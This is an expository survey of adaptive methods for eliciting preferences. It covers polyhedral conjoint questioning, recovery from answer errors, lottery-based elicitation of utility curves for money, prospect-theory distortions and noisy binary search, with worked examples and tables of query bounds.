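The questioner can make any cut by asking the customer to compare two suitable products. Let v be the first d weights, c a point on the cut, and α a vector perpendicular to the cut. The two products differ by αᵢ − α·c on each feature i from 1 to d, and by −α·c on the last feature. Because the weights sum to 1, the products' utilities differ by α·(v − c), so the customer values them equally exactly when v lies on the cut.

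To see how much a round achieves, place c at the origin and let the coordinate axes point in the d cutting directions. The answers reveal the sign of every coordinate of the true weights. By symmetry, suppose they are all positive or zero. The weights then lie in one corner piece of the ball, such as a quarter of a disc or an eighth of a sphere. Let s be the point whose coordinates all equal r/d. For any point v in the piece,

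|v − s|² = |v|² − (2r/d)(v₁ + … + v_d) + r²/d ≤ |v|² − (2r/d)|v| + r²/d.

The inequality holds because the sum of non-negative coordinates is at least the length of the vector. As |v| varies from 0 to r, the right-hand side follows a parabola that opens upwards, so it is largest at one of the two ends. It equals r²/d at |v| = 0 and r²(1 − 1/d) at |v| = r, and the second value is at least as large when d is 2 or more. A ball around s with radius

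r·√(1 − 1/d) = r·√(1 − 1/(N − 1))

therefore contains the whole piece. Every round of N − 1 queries shrinks the radius by at least this factor, so the consistent set converges to the true weights.

The guaranteed rate is slow, however. With N = 5, each round of four queries multiplies the radius by √(3/4), or about 0.866, so reducing the radius a hundredfold takes 33 rounds, or 132 queries. The one-bit bound is much lower, at 27 queries, because a hundredfold reduction in four dimensions divides the volume by 100⁴.

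The gap comes partly from the proof, which treats the remaining set as a full ball at the start of every round, and partly from the method, which can waste queries by fixing a whole round of cuts in advance. In Wei and colleagues' example with three features, the consistent set starts as a triangle, and the centre of the smallest ball around it lies on one of its sides. The second cut runs almost parallel to that side, so it removes only about 9% of the remaining area. If all weights in the set are equally likely, the answer to that query gives less than half a bit of information.

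Wei and colleagues compared their method with the older one on 100 simulated customers who chose between wireless headsets with four features. Each customer answered 30 queries without errors. After about ten queries, every weighting left in the new method's consistent set had the right signs, so it was clear which features each customer liked and disliked. The theoretical guarantee for this was 39 queries. Both methods shrank the diameter towards zero, but the older method's progress varied more between customers.

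This is a narrow test because the customers were very similar. Their weights on price, battery life and comfort varied around fixed averages with a standard deviation of only 0.05. The initial set was also a cube, a shape that suits cuts at right angles. If each cut runs parallel to a face, a round divides the cube into eight equal smaller cubes, and every customer's set shrinks at the same rate. This may be why the new method's diameters were identical for all 100 customers.

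### Predicting choices and recovering weights

Both methods choose each query based on earlier answers. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik studied how much a learner can achieve when it can't choose queries this way. They found that this depends on whether the goal is to predict the customer's choices between other pairs or to recover the weights themselves.

If the customer answers without errors, random queries are enough to predict the customer's choices. With m features, on the order of (m + log(1/δ))/ε queries let the learner predict all but a fraction ε of choices, with probability at least 1 − δ. If the constant factor is 1, predicting 95% of choices with 95% confidence takes about 260 queries for ten features. The result holds for any source of queries, provided the pairs to be predicted come from the same source.

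Recovering the weights from the same data may be impossible. In the earlier counterexample, one item in every pair is better on every feature, so all non-negative weights produce the same answers. Suppose one customer cares only about how quiet a product is and another only about how light it is. Their weight vectors, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are √2 apart, so any estimate is at least √2/2, or about 0.71, from one of them. The learner can still predict every choice by always naming the better item.

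The counterexample is extreme, and the polyhedral method excludes such pairs from the start. Random queries do reveal the weights if they test trade-offs in every direction. Suppose the difference vectors are equally likely to point in any direction. Two weight vectors separated by an angle θ (in radians) then give different predictions for a fraction θ/π of the pairs. A learner who predicts 99% of choices correctly must therefore have found the direction of the weights to within 1.8 degrees. In this favourable case, the number of random queries needed to reach an error of ε grows in proportion to 1/ε.

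Active learning needs far fewer queries and does not depend on a favourable source. Ge and colleagues' algorithm works through m − 1 mutually perpendicular directions one at a time. In each direction, it finds the two extremes of the consistent set, cuts the set halfway between them, and repeats until the set is narrow enough. The final set fits into a small cube, whose centre is the estimate. The centre is within ε of the true weights after on the order of m·log(√m/ε) queries. Like Wei and colleagues' method, the algorithm works only if the questioner can create any product needed to make a cut.

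Wei and colleagues describe their convergence result as the first of its kind for a deterministic polyhedral method. Ge and colleagues had already proved a faster rate for a closely related procedure in 2024. The table shows how many queries guarantee a hundredfold reduction in radius, starting from a ball and with no errors.

| Features | One-bit lower bound | Halving one direction at a time | Wei and colleagues' guarantee |
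|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 16 | 28 |
| 5 | 27 | 32 | 132 |
| 11 | 67 | 90 | 880 |
| 21 | 133 | 180 | 3,600 |

The guarantee in the last column grows roughly with the square of the number of features. Halving one direction at a time stays close to the lower bound because every query halves the set's width in the current direction, and later cuts never widen it. The table compares guarantees, but Wei and colleagues' method may do much better in practice, as it did in their headset test.

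### Near-ties

Errors make even prediction harder if they become more likely as two items approach equal utility. Ge and colleagues prove this by considering a source that offers only one pair, whose items are almost equally good. If the customer picks the better item 51% of the time, it takes about 6,800 answers for the majority to be right with 95% probability. At 50.1%, it takes about 680,000. The two items can be arbitrarily close in utility, so no fixed number of answers is enough for every source.

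This result depends on how Ge and colleagues count mistakes. Choosing the worse of two items counts as a full mistake, however small the difference between them. But a shop that recommends the slightly worse of two nearly equal flats loses almost nothing. The result is therefore more discouraging for someone who needs the exact ranking than for someone who wants to make good recommendations.

Prediction becomes feasible again if near-ties are rare. Ge and colleagues prove that a number of random queries polynomial in m and 1/ε is enough when the items are well spread out and the chance of error falls quickly enough as the utility gap grows. The logistic choice model and a similar model with normally distributed noise both meet the condition on errors.

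Random queries can also recover the weights when the answers have logistic errors, as long as the queries vary in every direction. The distance between the estimated and true weights shrinks in proportion to √(m/n) as the number of answers n grows, so halving it takes four times as many answers.

When answers may contain errors, Ge and colleagues' active learning algorithm repeats each query many times and follows the majority. If the vote is nearly tied, the true weights probably lie near the cut, so the algorithm records the cut's position as its estimate of the weights in that direction and moves on to the next direction.

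However, under the logistic model with σ = 1, the number of repeats per cut grows in proportion to m/ε². With five features and ε = 0.1, a single cut takes thousands of repeats. Ge and colleagues describe their bound as much better than the one for random queries, but their formula does not support this for logistic errors. Random queries that cover all directions need on the order of m/ε² answers in total, which is no more than the algorithm needs for one cut. The large advantage of active learning in the table therefore depends on error-free answers. Repetition also does not help if a customer repeats the same errors.

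### Recovering from a wrong answer

If no questions are repeated, a single mistake can permanently remove the true weights from the consistent set, as in the earlier example with one weight. Such mistakes are common even among careful customers. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, only 28% of customers answer 12 questions without an error, and the other 72% have their true weights removed from the set.

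Toubia, Hauser and Garcia repair the polyhedral method by keeping many sets at once. Their error model is equivalent to assuming that each answer is genuine with probability ρ and otherwise a random pick among the J products. If the customer chooses the best product with probability a, then

ρ = (J·a − 1)/(J − 1).

With four products and a = 0.7, ρ is 0.6. After two answers there are four possibilities. Both answers are genuine with probability 0.36, only the first with probability 0.24, only the second with probability 0.24, and neither with probability 0.16. Each possibility has its own polyhedron, built only from the answers it treats as genuine. The researchers use these probabilities as approximate weights for the polyhedra, and choose the next query using the weighted average of their centres and a combination of their longest axes. If a wrong answer excludes the true weights from one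 polyhedron, the polyhedra that ignore that answer still contain them.

The number of polyhedra doubles with each question and reaches 65,536 after 16 questions. To avoid delays during the interview, the program handles the most heavily weighted polyhedra first and stops after one second.

In simulations with eight questions, allowing for errors in customers' answers significantly improved the estimates in nine of 16 comparisons, but the gains were small. When customers answered fairly accurately and their tastes differed widely, the estimation error under hierarchical Bayes fell from 0.497 to 0.487. Adding prior information about the population's tastes helped much more, reducing the error to 0.448.

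A field study tested the questions on 2,255 wine drinkers in the United States, Australia and New Zealand. Each participant answered two sets of questions about wines and later ranked six cases of wine. Most had a 1 in 200 chance of winning a case, but for legal reasons the Australians' choice was hypothetical. In Australia and New Zealand, the correlation between predicted and actual rankings was 0.47 for the original polyhedral questions and 0.43 for a fixed design. It was 0.48 for the version that allows for errors and 0.45 for questions tailored to the average customer. In the United States, the corresponding figures were 0.30 and 0.29.

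These results support adaptive questions, but they provide little evidence about whether allowing for errors improves them, because the study was not designed to compare the two polyhedral versions directly. A programming mistake assigned both versions to 204 Australians, and the newer one did better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The choice of estimation method mattered more than the choice of questions. Averaged over all participants, hierarchical Bayes gave a correlation of 0.41, compared with 0.35 for the original analytic centre.

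Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013), as summarised by Wei and colleagues, instead give each answer a yes-or-no variable that records whether to reverse it, and they limit the number of reversals. A weighting stays in the consistent set as long as it contradicts no more answers than the limit allows. With 12 answers, a 10% error rate and up to two reversals, the true weights stay in the set for 89% of customers, compared with 28% when no reversals are allowed. They are still excluded if the customer makes three or more mistakes. The set is also larger, because it includes every weighting that fits any of the 79 ways to reverse at most two of the 12 answers.

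Sauré and Vielma (2019), in *Ellipsoidal Methods for Adaptive Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, start with a normal distribution over the weights and never discard any of them. They assume logistic errors, so the posterior after each answer is not exactly normal, and they replace it with the normal distribution that has the same mean and covariance. This calculation is fast because an answer depends on the weights only through the utility gap between the two products, so the update needs only one-dimensional integrals, however many features there are.

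The most probable weights form an ellipsoid. Each answer moves its centre and makes it narrower but never cuts any of it off, so later answers can correct a mistake. Noisier answers narrow it less. Suppose the questioner's estimate of the utility gap has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 before the answer. An error-free answer reduces the variance of the gap by 64%, whereas an answer with logistic errors and σ = 1 reduces it by only 17%.

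This approach also gives a more exact rule for choosing queries. Toubia, Hauser and Simester wanted the two choices to be equally likely and the remaining set to be compact, but they had no formula for balancing these aims. Sauré and Vielma show that the expected volume of the ellipsoid after an answer depends on two numbers, the expected utility gap between the products and the variance of that gap. A computer can therefore search for the best pair without checking every possible one, fast enough that there is no noticeable delay between questions.

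In Sauré and Vielma's experiments with simulated customers, the ellipsoidal method estimated weights and predicted choices better than the earlier geometric methods. It kept this advantage even when the initial distribution was centred on the wrong population average.

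## Eliciting a utility curve for money with lotteries

Utility for money is a curve with a value at every amount between the worst outcome and the best, whereas for a product with a fixed number of features, a questioner only has to find a fixed number of weights. Asking whether someone prefers $60 to $50 reveals nothing about the curve's shape, because nearly everyone prefers more money. Questioners therefore offer lotteries, which pay different amounts with stated probabilities.

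Under expected utility theory, a person values a lottery at the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Since the scale and offset of a utility function are arbitrary, the questioner can set the utility of the worst outcome to 0 and that of the best to 1. If the worst outcome is $0 and the best is $100, a gamble that pays $100 with probability p and otherwise nothing has an expected utility of p. Someone who prefers a sure $50 to this gamble has u(50) ≥ p, and someone who prefers the gamble has u(50) ≤ p.

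### Seven queries at one point

The probability acts as a threshold, so halving works as it did for a single weight. Suppose a person prefers the sure $50 when p is 1/2, the gamble at 3/4, the sure amount at 5/8 and 11/16, the gamble at 23/32, the sure amount at 45/64 and the gamble at 91/128. After these seven answers, u(50) lies between 90/128 and 91/128, or about 0.703 and 0.711.

What this implies about other amounts depends on the assumptions.

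| Assumptions about the curve | u(25) | u(49) | u(75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasing | 0 to 0.711 | 0 to 0.711 | 0.703 to 1 |
| Increasing, slope at most 2 | 0.203 to 0.500 | 0.683 to 0.711 | 0.703 to 1 |
| Increasing and concave | 0.352 to 0.566 | 0.689 to 0.705 | 0.852 to 1 |
| All three | 0.352 to 0.500 | 0.689 to 0.705 | 0.852 to 1 |

If we know only that the curve increases, it could jump just below $50, so the seven answers barely constrain the utility of $49. A slope limit rules out such jumps. The limit L is a multiple of the slope of the straight line from the worst outcome to the best, so L = 2 means that no dollar adds more than 0.02 to utility.

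On a concave utility curve, each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before. Under expected utility, this means that the person never prefers a gamble to its average payout. The curve lies on or above the straight line between any two known points, and on or below that line's extensions beyond them. Concavity also makes the first of the seven queries unnecessary, because every risk-averse person accepts $50 over a 50% chance of $100.

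The lowest and highest possible utilities at each amount form a band around the true curve. Chen, Liu and Xu (2026) show in *Maximum Utility Split Method for Utility Preference Elicitation* that for concave curves, the lower edge of the band is itself a possible utility function, but the upper edge usually isn't. In the example, someone with u(25) = 0.566 must have a straight curve from $25 to $100, which makes u(75) about 0.855 rather than 1.

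### A curve as a list of increments

To compute with curves, researchers usually approximate them with straight pieces. Put breakpoints at $0, $25, $50, $75 and $100, and let v₁ to v₄ be the rise in utility over each interval. These increments are non-negative and sum to 1, which leaves three unknowns. Because $60 is 40% of the way from $50 to $75,

u(60) = v₁ + v₂ + 0.4v₃.

The expected utility of any lottery is likewise a weighted sum of the increments. If someone prefers a sure $60 to an 80% chance of $100, then v₁ + v₂ + 0.4v₃ ≥ 0.8. Each such answer restricts the increments to a half-space, so the consistent set is again a polyhedron. Concavity adds the inequalities v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ v₃ ≥ v₄, and a slope limit of 2 means each increment is at most 0.5.

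Methods for finding product weights can now work on the increments. Wei and colleagues apply their right-angle cuts and prove that the consistent set shrinks by the same factor per round, provided the true curve is made of straight pieces between the chosen breakpoints. The queries are harder to answer, though. Comparing a sure amount with a two-outcome gamble can't produce every cut, so some of their lotteries have more outcomes. In their example, where amounts run from 0 to 4, one query offers a choice between a 75.1% chance of 0.5 and a lottery with a 24.6% chance of 1.5 and a 0.3% chance of 2.5. They acknowledge that such lotteries may lead to more mistakes.

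If the true curve bends between breakpoints, even a correct answer can produce a wrong cut. In an example from Wei and colleagues, expressed here in dollars, the breakpoints are $0, $10, $50 and $100, and the true utility of $x is 1 − (1 − x/100)². The person compares a sure $30 with a gamble that pays $10 with probability 45% and $50 with probability 55%. They choose the sure $30, which has a utility of 0.510, over the gamble, which has an expected utility of 0.498. But the straight-piece approximation gives $30 a utility of only 0.470, so the choice would imply that $10 has a higher utility than $50. Wei and colleagues avoid this by offering only amounts that are breakpoints, where the approximation matches the true curve.

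### Spacing and width

Two errors therefore remain after any number of queries. Each breakpoint is known only to within an interval, which more queries there can narrow. The curve between breakpoints is also partly undetermined, however many queries are asked at the breakpoints.

Wei and colleagues prove that an increasing curve with slope at most L differs from its piecewise linear approximation by at most L·h/4, where h is the widest spacing between breakpoints as a fraction of the whole range. To see why, suppose the curve rises by Δ over an interval of width h. It gets furthest above the straight line if it climbs at slope L until it has gained Δ and then stays flat. At the corner it is Δ − Δ²/(L·h) above the line, which reaches its maximum of L·h/4 when Δ is L·h/2. With L = 2 and breakpoints $25 apart, the error can be 0.125, sixteen times the width of the interval that seven queries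 left for the utility of $50. Reducing the error to that width, 1/128, requires breakpoints about $1.56 apart.

Whatever lotteries a questioner chooses, finding the whole curve accurately can take many more queries than finding a single point on it. A curve can follow the straight line from worst to best but bulge slightly above or below it in each of 128 equal intervals. If its slope stays between 0 and 2, each bulge can reach 1/256. There are 2¹²⁸ curves with bulges of this size, and any two of them are at least 1/128 apart somewhere. By the one-bit bound, a questioner needs at least 128 answers to guarantee that the remaining curves differ by less than 1/128 everywhere. Doubling the accuracy doubles this minimum, whereas doubling the accuracy at a single point takes only one more query.

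Concave curves can't alternate so freely, so the same kind of argument gives a minimum of only eight queries for them, and quadrupling the accuracy only doubles that minimum. Knowing that a person is risk averse therefore saves many queries.

### Choosing the next lottery

Chen and colleagues compare four ways of choosing a sure amount and a gamble:

- Random utility split always uses the gamble between the worst and best outcomes. It picks the sure amount at random, then sets the probability to halve the band at that amount.
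- Random relative utility split also picks the gamble's two outcomes at random. The sure amount is halfway between them, and the probability again halves the band there.
- The modified polyhedral method applies the polyhedral method for product weights to the increments, and adds the amounts in each query to the breakpoints.
- Maximum utility split, which Chen and colleagues propose, uses the worst-to-best gamble but places the sure amount where the band is widest.

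Suppose the curve is concave with slope at most 10. Before the person answers any queries, the band is widest at $10, where u could be anything from 0.1 to 1. Maximum utility split therefore offers a sure $10 against a 55% chance of $100. If the person takes the $10, the area of the band falls by half. Random utility split might instead offer $70 against an 85% chance of $100. If the person took the $70, the area would fall by only a sixth.

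For concave curves, a computer can find the band's widest point by solving a series of linear programs, even though the problem involves every possible curve. Chen and colleagues prove that each edge of the band has at most two straight pieces between neighbouring query points. The widest point must therefore be at a query point or a corner, so the computer only has to check those points.

They also prove that the band always closes. When enough queries have accumulated, two of them must be at nearly the same amount. The first halved the band there, and the slope limit stops the band from being much wider at the second. The widest gap therefore keeps falling, and after m − 1 error-free answers every remaining curve is within

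40·L·log₂(m)/m

of the true one. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the minimum rate for increasing curves with a given slope limit. The constants are very cautious. With L = 10, even a more exact version of the theorem needs about 4,400 queries to guarantee an error below 0.1. The proof also uses only the slope limit and the fact that utility increases, so it doesn't reflect the help that concavity gives.

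### Which method narrows the band fastest

Chen and colleagues tested the four methods on a simulated person whose utility was proportional to 1 − e^(−6x), for x from 0 to 1. All four methods assumed that the curve was concave and had slope at most 10. Across 50 queries, maximum utility split narrowed the band fastest, measured either by its area or by its largest gap. Its first two queries on this curve, at $10 and about $18 on the dollar scale, reduce the largest gap from 0.90 to 0.82 and then to 0.41.

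The first 21 queries from random relative utility split did not change the consistent curve with the greatest area beneath it. That curve reaches a utility of 1 at $10 and stays there for all larger amounts, so no choice among those amounts can contradict it. The modified polyhedral method had the same problem for 31 queries when its starting breakpoints were $0, $25, $75 and $100. It did much better with a breakpoint at $10.

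In a second test, the simulated person was an investor, and a program recommended portfolios based on the answers so far. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference in weekly return between the recommended portfolio and the one the investor's true utility would choose, in percentage points. Without any answers, the difference was 2.42.

| Method | 11 answers | 22 answers | 44 answers |
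|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum utility split | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Random utility split | 1.88 | 1.69 | 1.24 |
| Random relative utility split | 2.07 | 1.93 | 1.78 |
| Modified polyhedral, breakpoints at $25 and $75 | 1.73 | 1.91 | 1.83 |
| Modified polyhedral, breakpoint at $10 | 1.56 | 1.28 | 1.05 |

Maximum utility split did better after 11 answers than any other method after 44, but the test set-up favored it. The investor had $10,000 on a scale that ran to $100,000, so almost every outcome was close to a tenth of the maximum. With a slope limit of 10, the method asks its first question at that point. Both tests also used a single utility function and error-free answers. A mistaken answer can permanently exclude the true curve, as in the polyhedral method for product weights.

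The method also takes longer to compute than random choice. It took about 250 seconds to generate 40 queries, compared with 4 seconds for random utility split and 1,059 to 6,470 seconds for the modified polyhedral method.

### Curves of unknown shape

Wei and colleagues drop concavity and assume only an increasing curve with a slope limit. Their algorithm works in rounds. It makes right-angle cuts until the radius of the smallest ball around the consistent set has at least halved (or fallen by some other chosen factor), and then splits the widest interval with a new breakpoint. At the start of each round, every remaining curve is within

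L·h/2 + 2√(N − 1)·r

of the true one, where N is the number of intervals and r is the radius of the ball. The first term comes from the spacing, since the true curve and the candidate can each stray by L·h/4. The second comes from the uncertainty at the breakpoints.

Adding a breakpoint reduces the first term but can increase the second, because the questioner knows how much utility rises over the old interval but not how much of that rise occurs in each half. Wei and colleagues show that each added breakpoint increases the radius by at most L·h, and that both terms eventually shrink to zero.

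In their test, utility was proportional to 1 − e^(−6x) for amounts from 0 to 4, so nearly all of the rise came before 0.6. With starting breakpoints at 0, 0.6, 2 and 4, the largest average gap between a remaining curve and the true one was 0.043 after 15 queries and still 0.037 after 62. Until then, the algorithm had put every new breakpoint in the flat part of the curve, where the intervals were widest. Once it split the interval from 0 to 0.6, this gap fell to 0.019 after 80 queries and 0.014 after 100. After 100 queries, the maximum gap at any single point was still 0.20 for at least one remaining curve.

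The starting breakpoints 0, 3, 3.5 and 4 worked better, despite looking worse, because the widest interval contained the steep part of the curve. The average gap reached 0.022 after 54 queries.

After 100 queries, the bound was still too loose to be useful. The spacing was 0.5, so with L = 6 the first term alone was 1.5, and utilities can't differ by more than 1. Getting that term below 0.1 takes at least 120 intervals. Every round uses at least one query per unknown, so the total would be at least 7,000 queries.

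### When people distort probabilities

All these methods assume that people weight outcomes by their stated probabilities. In cumulative prospect theory, a person instead treats a probability p of winning as a decision weight w(p). The distortion function w typically overweights small probabilities and underweights large ones. Such a person prefers a sure amount x to the worst-to-best gamble when u(x) ≥ w(p), which is the same as

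w⁻¹(u(x)) ≥ p.

A questioner who uses only worst-to-best gambles and assumes expected utility will therefore find w⁻¹(u(x)) instead of u(x). If that curve has the assumed shape, the questioner can't detect the mistake from the answers. The person whose u(50) was estimated to be near 0.707 might actually value money in proportion to its amount and treat a 70.7% chance as if it were 50%.

Varying the amounts while holding the probability fixed separates the two curves. Suppose a person is indifferent between an even chance of $20 or $10 and an even chance of a dollars or nothing, and also between an even chance of a or $10 and an even chance of b or nothing. In both cases, switching to the second lottery lowers the smaller prize from $10 to nothing and raises the larger prize, whose weight stays the same. The two increases must therefore add equal utility, so u(a) − u(20) = u(b) − u(a), whatever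 the weight is. However, it takes several choices to locate each point of indifference.

Zhang, Delage and Xu (2026), in *Adaptive Preference Elicitation in Preference Robust CPT-Based Shortfall*, extend the polyhedral method to this theory, which requires learning a value function for gains and losses relative to a reference point and separate distortion functions for gains and losses. Splitting each curve into straight pieces is no longer enough to make the consistent set a polyhedron, because the value of a lottery multiplies an unknown weight by an unknown utility. They therefore design four types of query whose answers still give linear inequalities. They first learn each half of the value function together with its distortion function, then use the distortions to learn the whole value function.

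The extra curves add many unknowns. With ten straight pieces per curve, expected utility over gains has nine unknowns, and adding one distortion function brings the total to 18. The full theory has 37, since the value function needs ten pieces on each side of the reference point and the two sides share one scale. By the one-bit bound, narrowing the typical range of every unknown tenfold takes at least 30 queries under expected utility, 60 with one distortion function and 123 under the full theory. Zhang and colleagues assume that the value function is S-shaped and the distortions have an inverse S shape, which makes the initial set smaller but doesn't change the minimum number of queries for each further tenfold reduction.

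## Locating a person's tastes when answers contain errors

If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, the probability that 20 answers are all correct is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. A questioner who rules out every utility function that contradicts an answer would therefore rule out the true one about 88% of the time. Repaired versions of the polyhedral method handle errors by keeping several sets of possible utility functions or reversing a few answers. A posterior can allow for any number of mistakes, because no answer reduces a region's probability to zero.

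### Reweighting regions

Under the constant-error model with p = 0.1, a region that contradicts an answer becomes nine times less probable relative to the regions that agree with it. When the true utility function and another one disagree on a query, the person's answer contradicts the other function nine times in ten and, by mistake, the true one one time in ten. Each such query therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the true function by a geometric average of 9^0.8, or 5.8.

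In the earlier example, a person whose true weight on quiet is 0.3 picks the wrong flat in the first query. With exact halving, later answers could lower the estimate only to 0.5. The questioner can instead set each new threshold at the median of the posterior, so that half the probability lies on each side. After the mistake, 10% of the probability remains below 0.5. The next three thresholds are 0.72, 0.60 and 0.53, and the person answers all three queries correctly. Each correct answer multiplies the probability below 0.5 by 1.8, raising it from 10% to 18%, 32% and then 58%. The median is then 0.43, back in the correct half of the interval.

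### What a noisy answer is worth

With the threshold at the median, both answers are equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of one bit. Part of that bit is only noise. Even a questioner who knew w exactly couldn't predict the answer with certainty, and the remaining unpredictability is

H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

An answer can therefore reveal at most 1 − H(p) bits about the person's tastes. The table applies this limit to a questioner who wants to place w in one of 1,024 equal intervals, which takes ten bits.

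| Error rate | Bits per answer | Answers that carry ten bits | Noisy binary search, average for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.53 | 19 | at most 33 |
| 25% | 0.19 | 53 | at most 84 |
| 40% | 0.03 | 344 | at most 513 |

Locating the tastes of someone who answers wrongly 40% of the time takes about 34 times as many queries as it does for someone who never errs.

The last column comes from a method that Marat Burnashev and Kamil Zigangirov published in 1974. The method first divides the range into small intervals with equal probability. In each round, the questioner finds the interval that contains the posterior median and uses one of its two ends as the threshold. *Optimal query complexity for private sequential learning against eavesdropping* (2019) describes this choice as a random draw that favours whichever end splits the probability more evenly. An earlier scheme by Michael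 Horstein uses the median itself, as in the example above. *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) explains that using only the ends of fixed intervals makes the chance of a wrong result easier to analyse.

For n intervals and a failure probability of δ, the average number of queries is at most

(log₂ n + log₂(1/δ) + log₂((1 − p)/p)) / (1 − H(p)),

according to *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023). The number of intervals enters only through its logarithm, so doubling the precision adds about two queries when p is 0.1. Taking majority votes on ordinary halving queries costs more. To be 95% sure of all ten halvings, the questioner needs the best of seven answers to each, or about 44 answers in total when voting stops as soon as four agree.

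Precision improves exponentially with the number of answers because the error rate stays the same however close the threshold is to the true value. A query at the median yields 0.53 bits whether the posterior is wide or narrow. Each answer therefore multiplies the posterior's typical width by about 2^(−0.53), or 0.69, compared with 0.5 if answers had no errors.

### Why close choices slow the search

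Logistic errors remove this advantage. As the questioner's estimate approaches w, the best thresholds do too, so the two flats on offer become nearly equal in utility and the person chooses between them almost at random.

One dimension is enough to show how much this costs. If flat A is quieter by q points and flat B is closer by c points, the utility gap is (q + c)(w − t), where t is the threshold c/(q + c). Writing k for (q + c)/σ, the person picks A with probability

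1 / (1 + e^(−k(w − t))).

The number k measures how steeply the choice probability changes with w. Suppose the posterior is roughly normal with standard deviation s, and the questioner sets t at its centre. The rest takes three steps:

1. When k·s is small, the curve is nearly straight around t, so the person picks A with probability close to 1/2 + k(w − t)/4.
2. A choice made with probability 1/2 + e has an entropy about 2e²/ln 2 bits below that of a coin flip. Averaging over the posterior gives an information gain of about k²s²/(8·ln 2) bits.
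3. Losing that much entropy shrinks s by a fraction k²s²/8, which is the same as adding k²/4 to 1/s².

After n answers, 1/s² has therefore grown by about n·k²/4, and for large n

s ≈ 2/(k·√n).

Halving the uncertainty s takes four times as many answers. Each time s halves, the next answer gives a quarter as many bits. With k = 10, an answer gives about 0.0018 bits when s is 0.01 and 0.000018 bits when s is 0.001.

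| Standard deviation of w | Answers with constant 10% errors (minimum) | Answers with logistic errors, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9 | 400 |
| 0.001 | 15 | 40,000 |
| 0.0001 | 22 | 4,000,000 |

Early answers are much more informative than this formula implies. While the posterior is wide, most of its weights are far from the threshold, and a person with those weights would choose reliably, so the search starts almost as fast as error-free halving. It slows once s falls to about 1/k, when the questioner's uncertainty about the utility gap is about as large as the noise.

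Avoiding close choices doesn't help, because it makes the answers more predictable as well as more reliable. If the questioner moves the threshold away from w until the person errs only 10% of the time, each answer contributes only 36% as much to 1/s² as it would with the threshold at w.

*Information-based complexity, feedback and dynamics in convex programming* (2010) reports a result by Castro and Nowak that covers both error models. Excess risk is how much more often a learner mispredicts answers than someone who knows the true threshold. If the gap between the error rate and one half shrinks in proportion to the distance from the threshold raised to the power κ − 1, the best possible excess risk after n queries shrinks like n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)). Logistic errors have κ = 2, which gives 1/n. Excess risk then grows with the square of the error in w, so the error in w shrinks like 1/√n, as in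 the derivation above. With κ = 1, the error rate stays clear of one half right up to the threshold, and the best possible excess risk shrinks exponentially with n.

The questioner can sometimes raise k by asking about larger differences. A choice between two flats that differ by 7 points of quiet and 3 points of closeness divides the possible tastes at the same point as a choice between two that differ by 0.7 and 0.3. With σ = 1, the first pair has k = 10 and the second has k = 1, so reaching a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 400 answers with the first and 40,000 with the second. A person who never made errors would answer both queries the same way. The advantage is real only if people find large trade-offs easier to judge, as the logistic formula assumes.

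### An ideal point among 10,000 foods

In *Active embedding search via noisy paired comparisons*, Canal, Massimino and colleagues (2019) study the same problem in several dimensions. They use Jamieson and Nowak's model, in which people prefer items closer to their own ideal point on a map. Here they try to find the ideal point itself, and they assume that errors in the person's answers follow a logistic model.

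For their experiments, Canal and colleagues built a map of 10,000 foods from 958,479 public judgements about which of two foods is more similar to a third. They don't count those judgements among the queries needed to locate a person's tastes, because the same map can be used for every later user.

How steeply the choice probability changes as the ideal point moves away from the bisector may depend on the pair. Canal and colleagues consider three possibilities:

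- The steepness grows in proportion to the distance between the two foods. Very different foods are then the easiest to compare, as in the flats example.
- The steepness is the same for every pair, so only the distance from the ideal point to the bisector matters.
- The steepness first rises with the distance between the foods and then falls, because people struggle to compare things that have little in common. With their formula, it peaks when the foods are half a unit apart.

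Which queries are best depends on the model. A questioner who believes the first model will offer foods from opposite ends of the map, but under the third model, the answers would be almost entirely noise.

### A floor under the error

Canal and colleagues prove that no way of choosing queries, and no way of estimating from the answers, can push the mean squared error after i answers below

d·2^(−2i/d) / (2πe),

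where the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere in a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. The proof combines three facts. The prior has an entropy of zero, and each answer lowers it by at most one bit on average, so the expected entropy after i answers is at least −i. Among distributions with a given covariance matrix, the normal has the highest entropy, and its entropy rises with the determinant of that matrix. An entropy of at least −i therefore requires the determinant to be above a certain minimum. Finally, the mean squared error is the sum of the variances in d perpendicular directions, and this sum is at least d times their geometric mean.

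Taking square roots turns the floor into a distance.

| Answers | Smallest possible typical error, d = 4 | Smallest possible typical error, d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| 40 | 0.0005 | 0.27 |
| 80 | 0.0000005 | 0.07 |

Before any answers, the typical error in locating a person's ideal point is 0.58 in four dimensions and 1.29 in 20. Halving the lowest achievable error takes d answers in d dimensions, so 20 perfect answers could locate the ideal point closely in four dimensions but could cut the error by only a little more than half in 20.

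The floor contains no noise term because its proof uses only the fact that each answer gives at most one bit. Canal and colleagues suspect that a sharper proof would include one, and the one-dimensional calculation supports this. Once the uncertainty is small, an answer adds at most k²/4 to the precision (one over the variance) in a single direction. Spreading n answers evenly over d directions leaves a variance of about 4d/(k²n) in each. With k = 10 and d = 4, the typical error after 80 answers is about 0.09, far above the floor of 0.0000005. For this kind of noise, the floor is useful mainly for the first few answers per dimension.

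### Choosing pairs when the person is unsure too

Canal and colleagues would ideally choose the query with the highest information gain. This is the entropy of the answer as the questioner sees it, minus the entropy that would remain if the questioner knew the person's ideal point. A good query is therefore one whose answer the questioner can't predict but the person can give reliably. A choice between two identical dishes has no information gain because the person picks at random, even though the questioner can't predict the answer.

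Calculating the gain requires drawing a sample of possible ideal points from the posterior and checking every candidate pair against every point in the sample. Ten thousand foods make about 50 million pairs, so the experiments used only a random fraction of them in each round. Canal and colleagues also propose two rules that require less computation.

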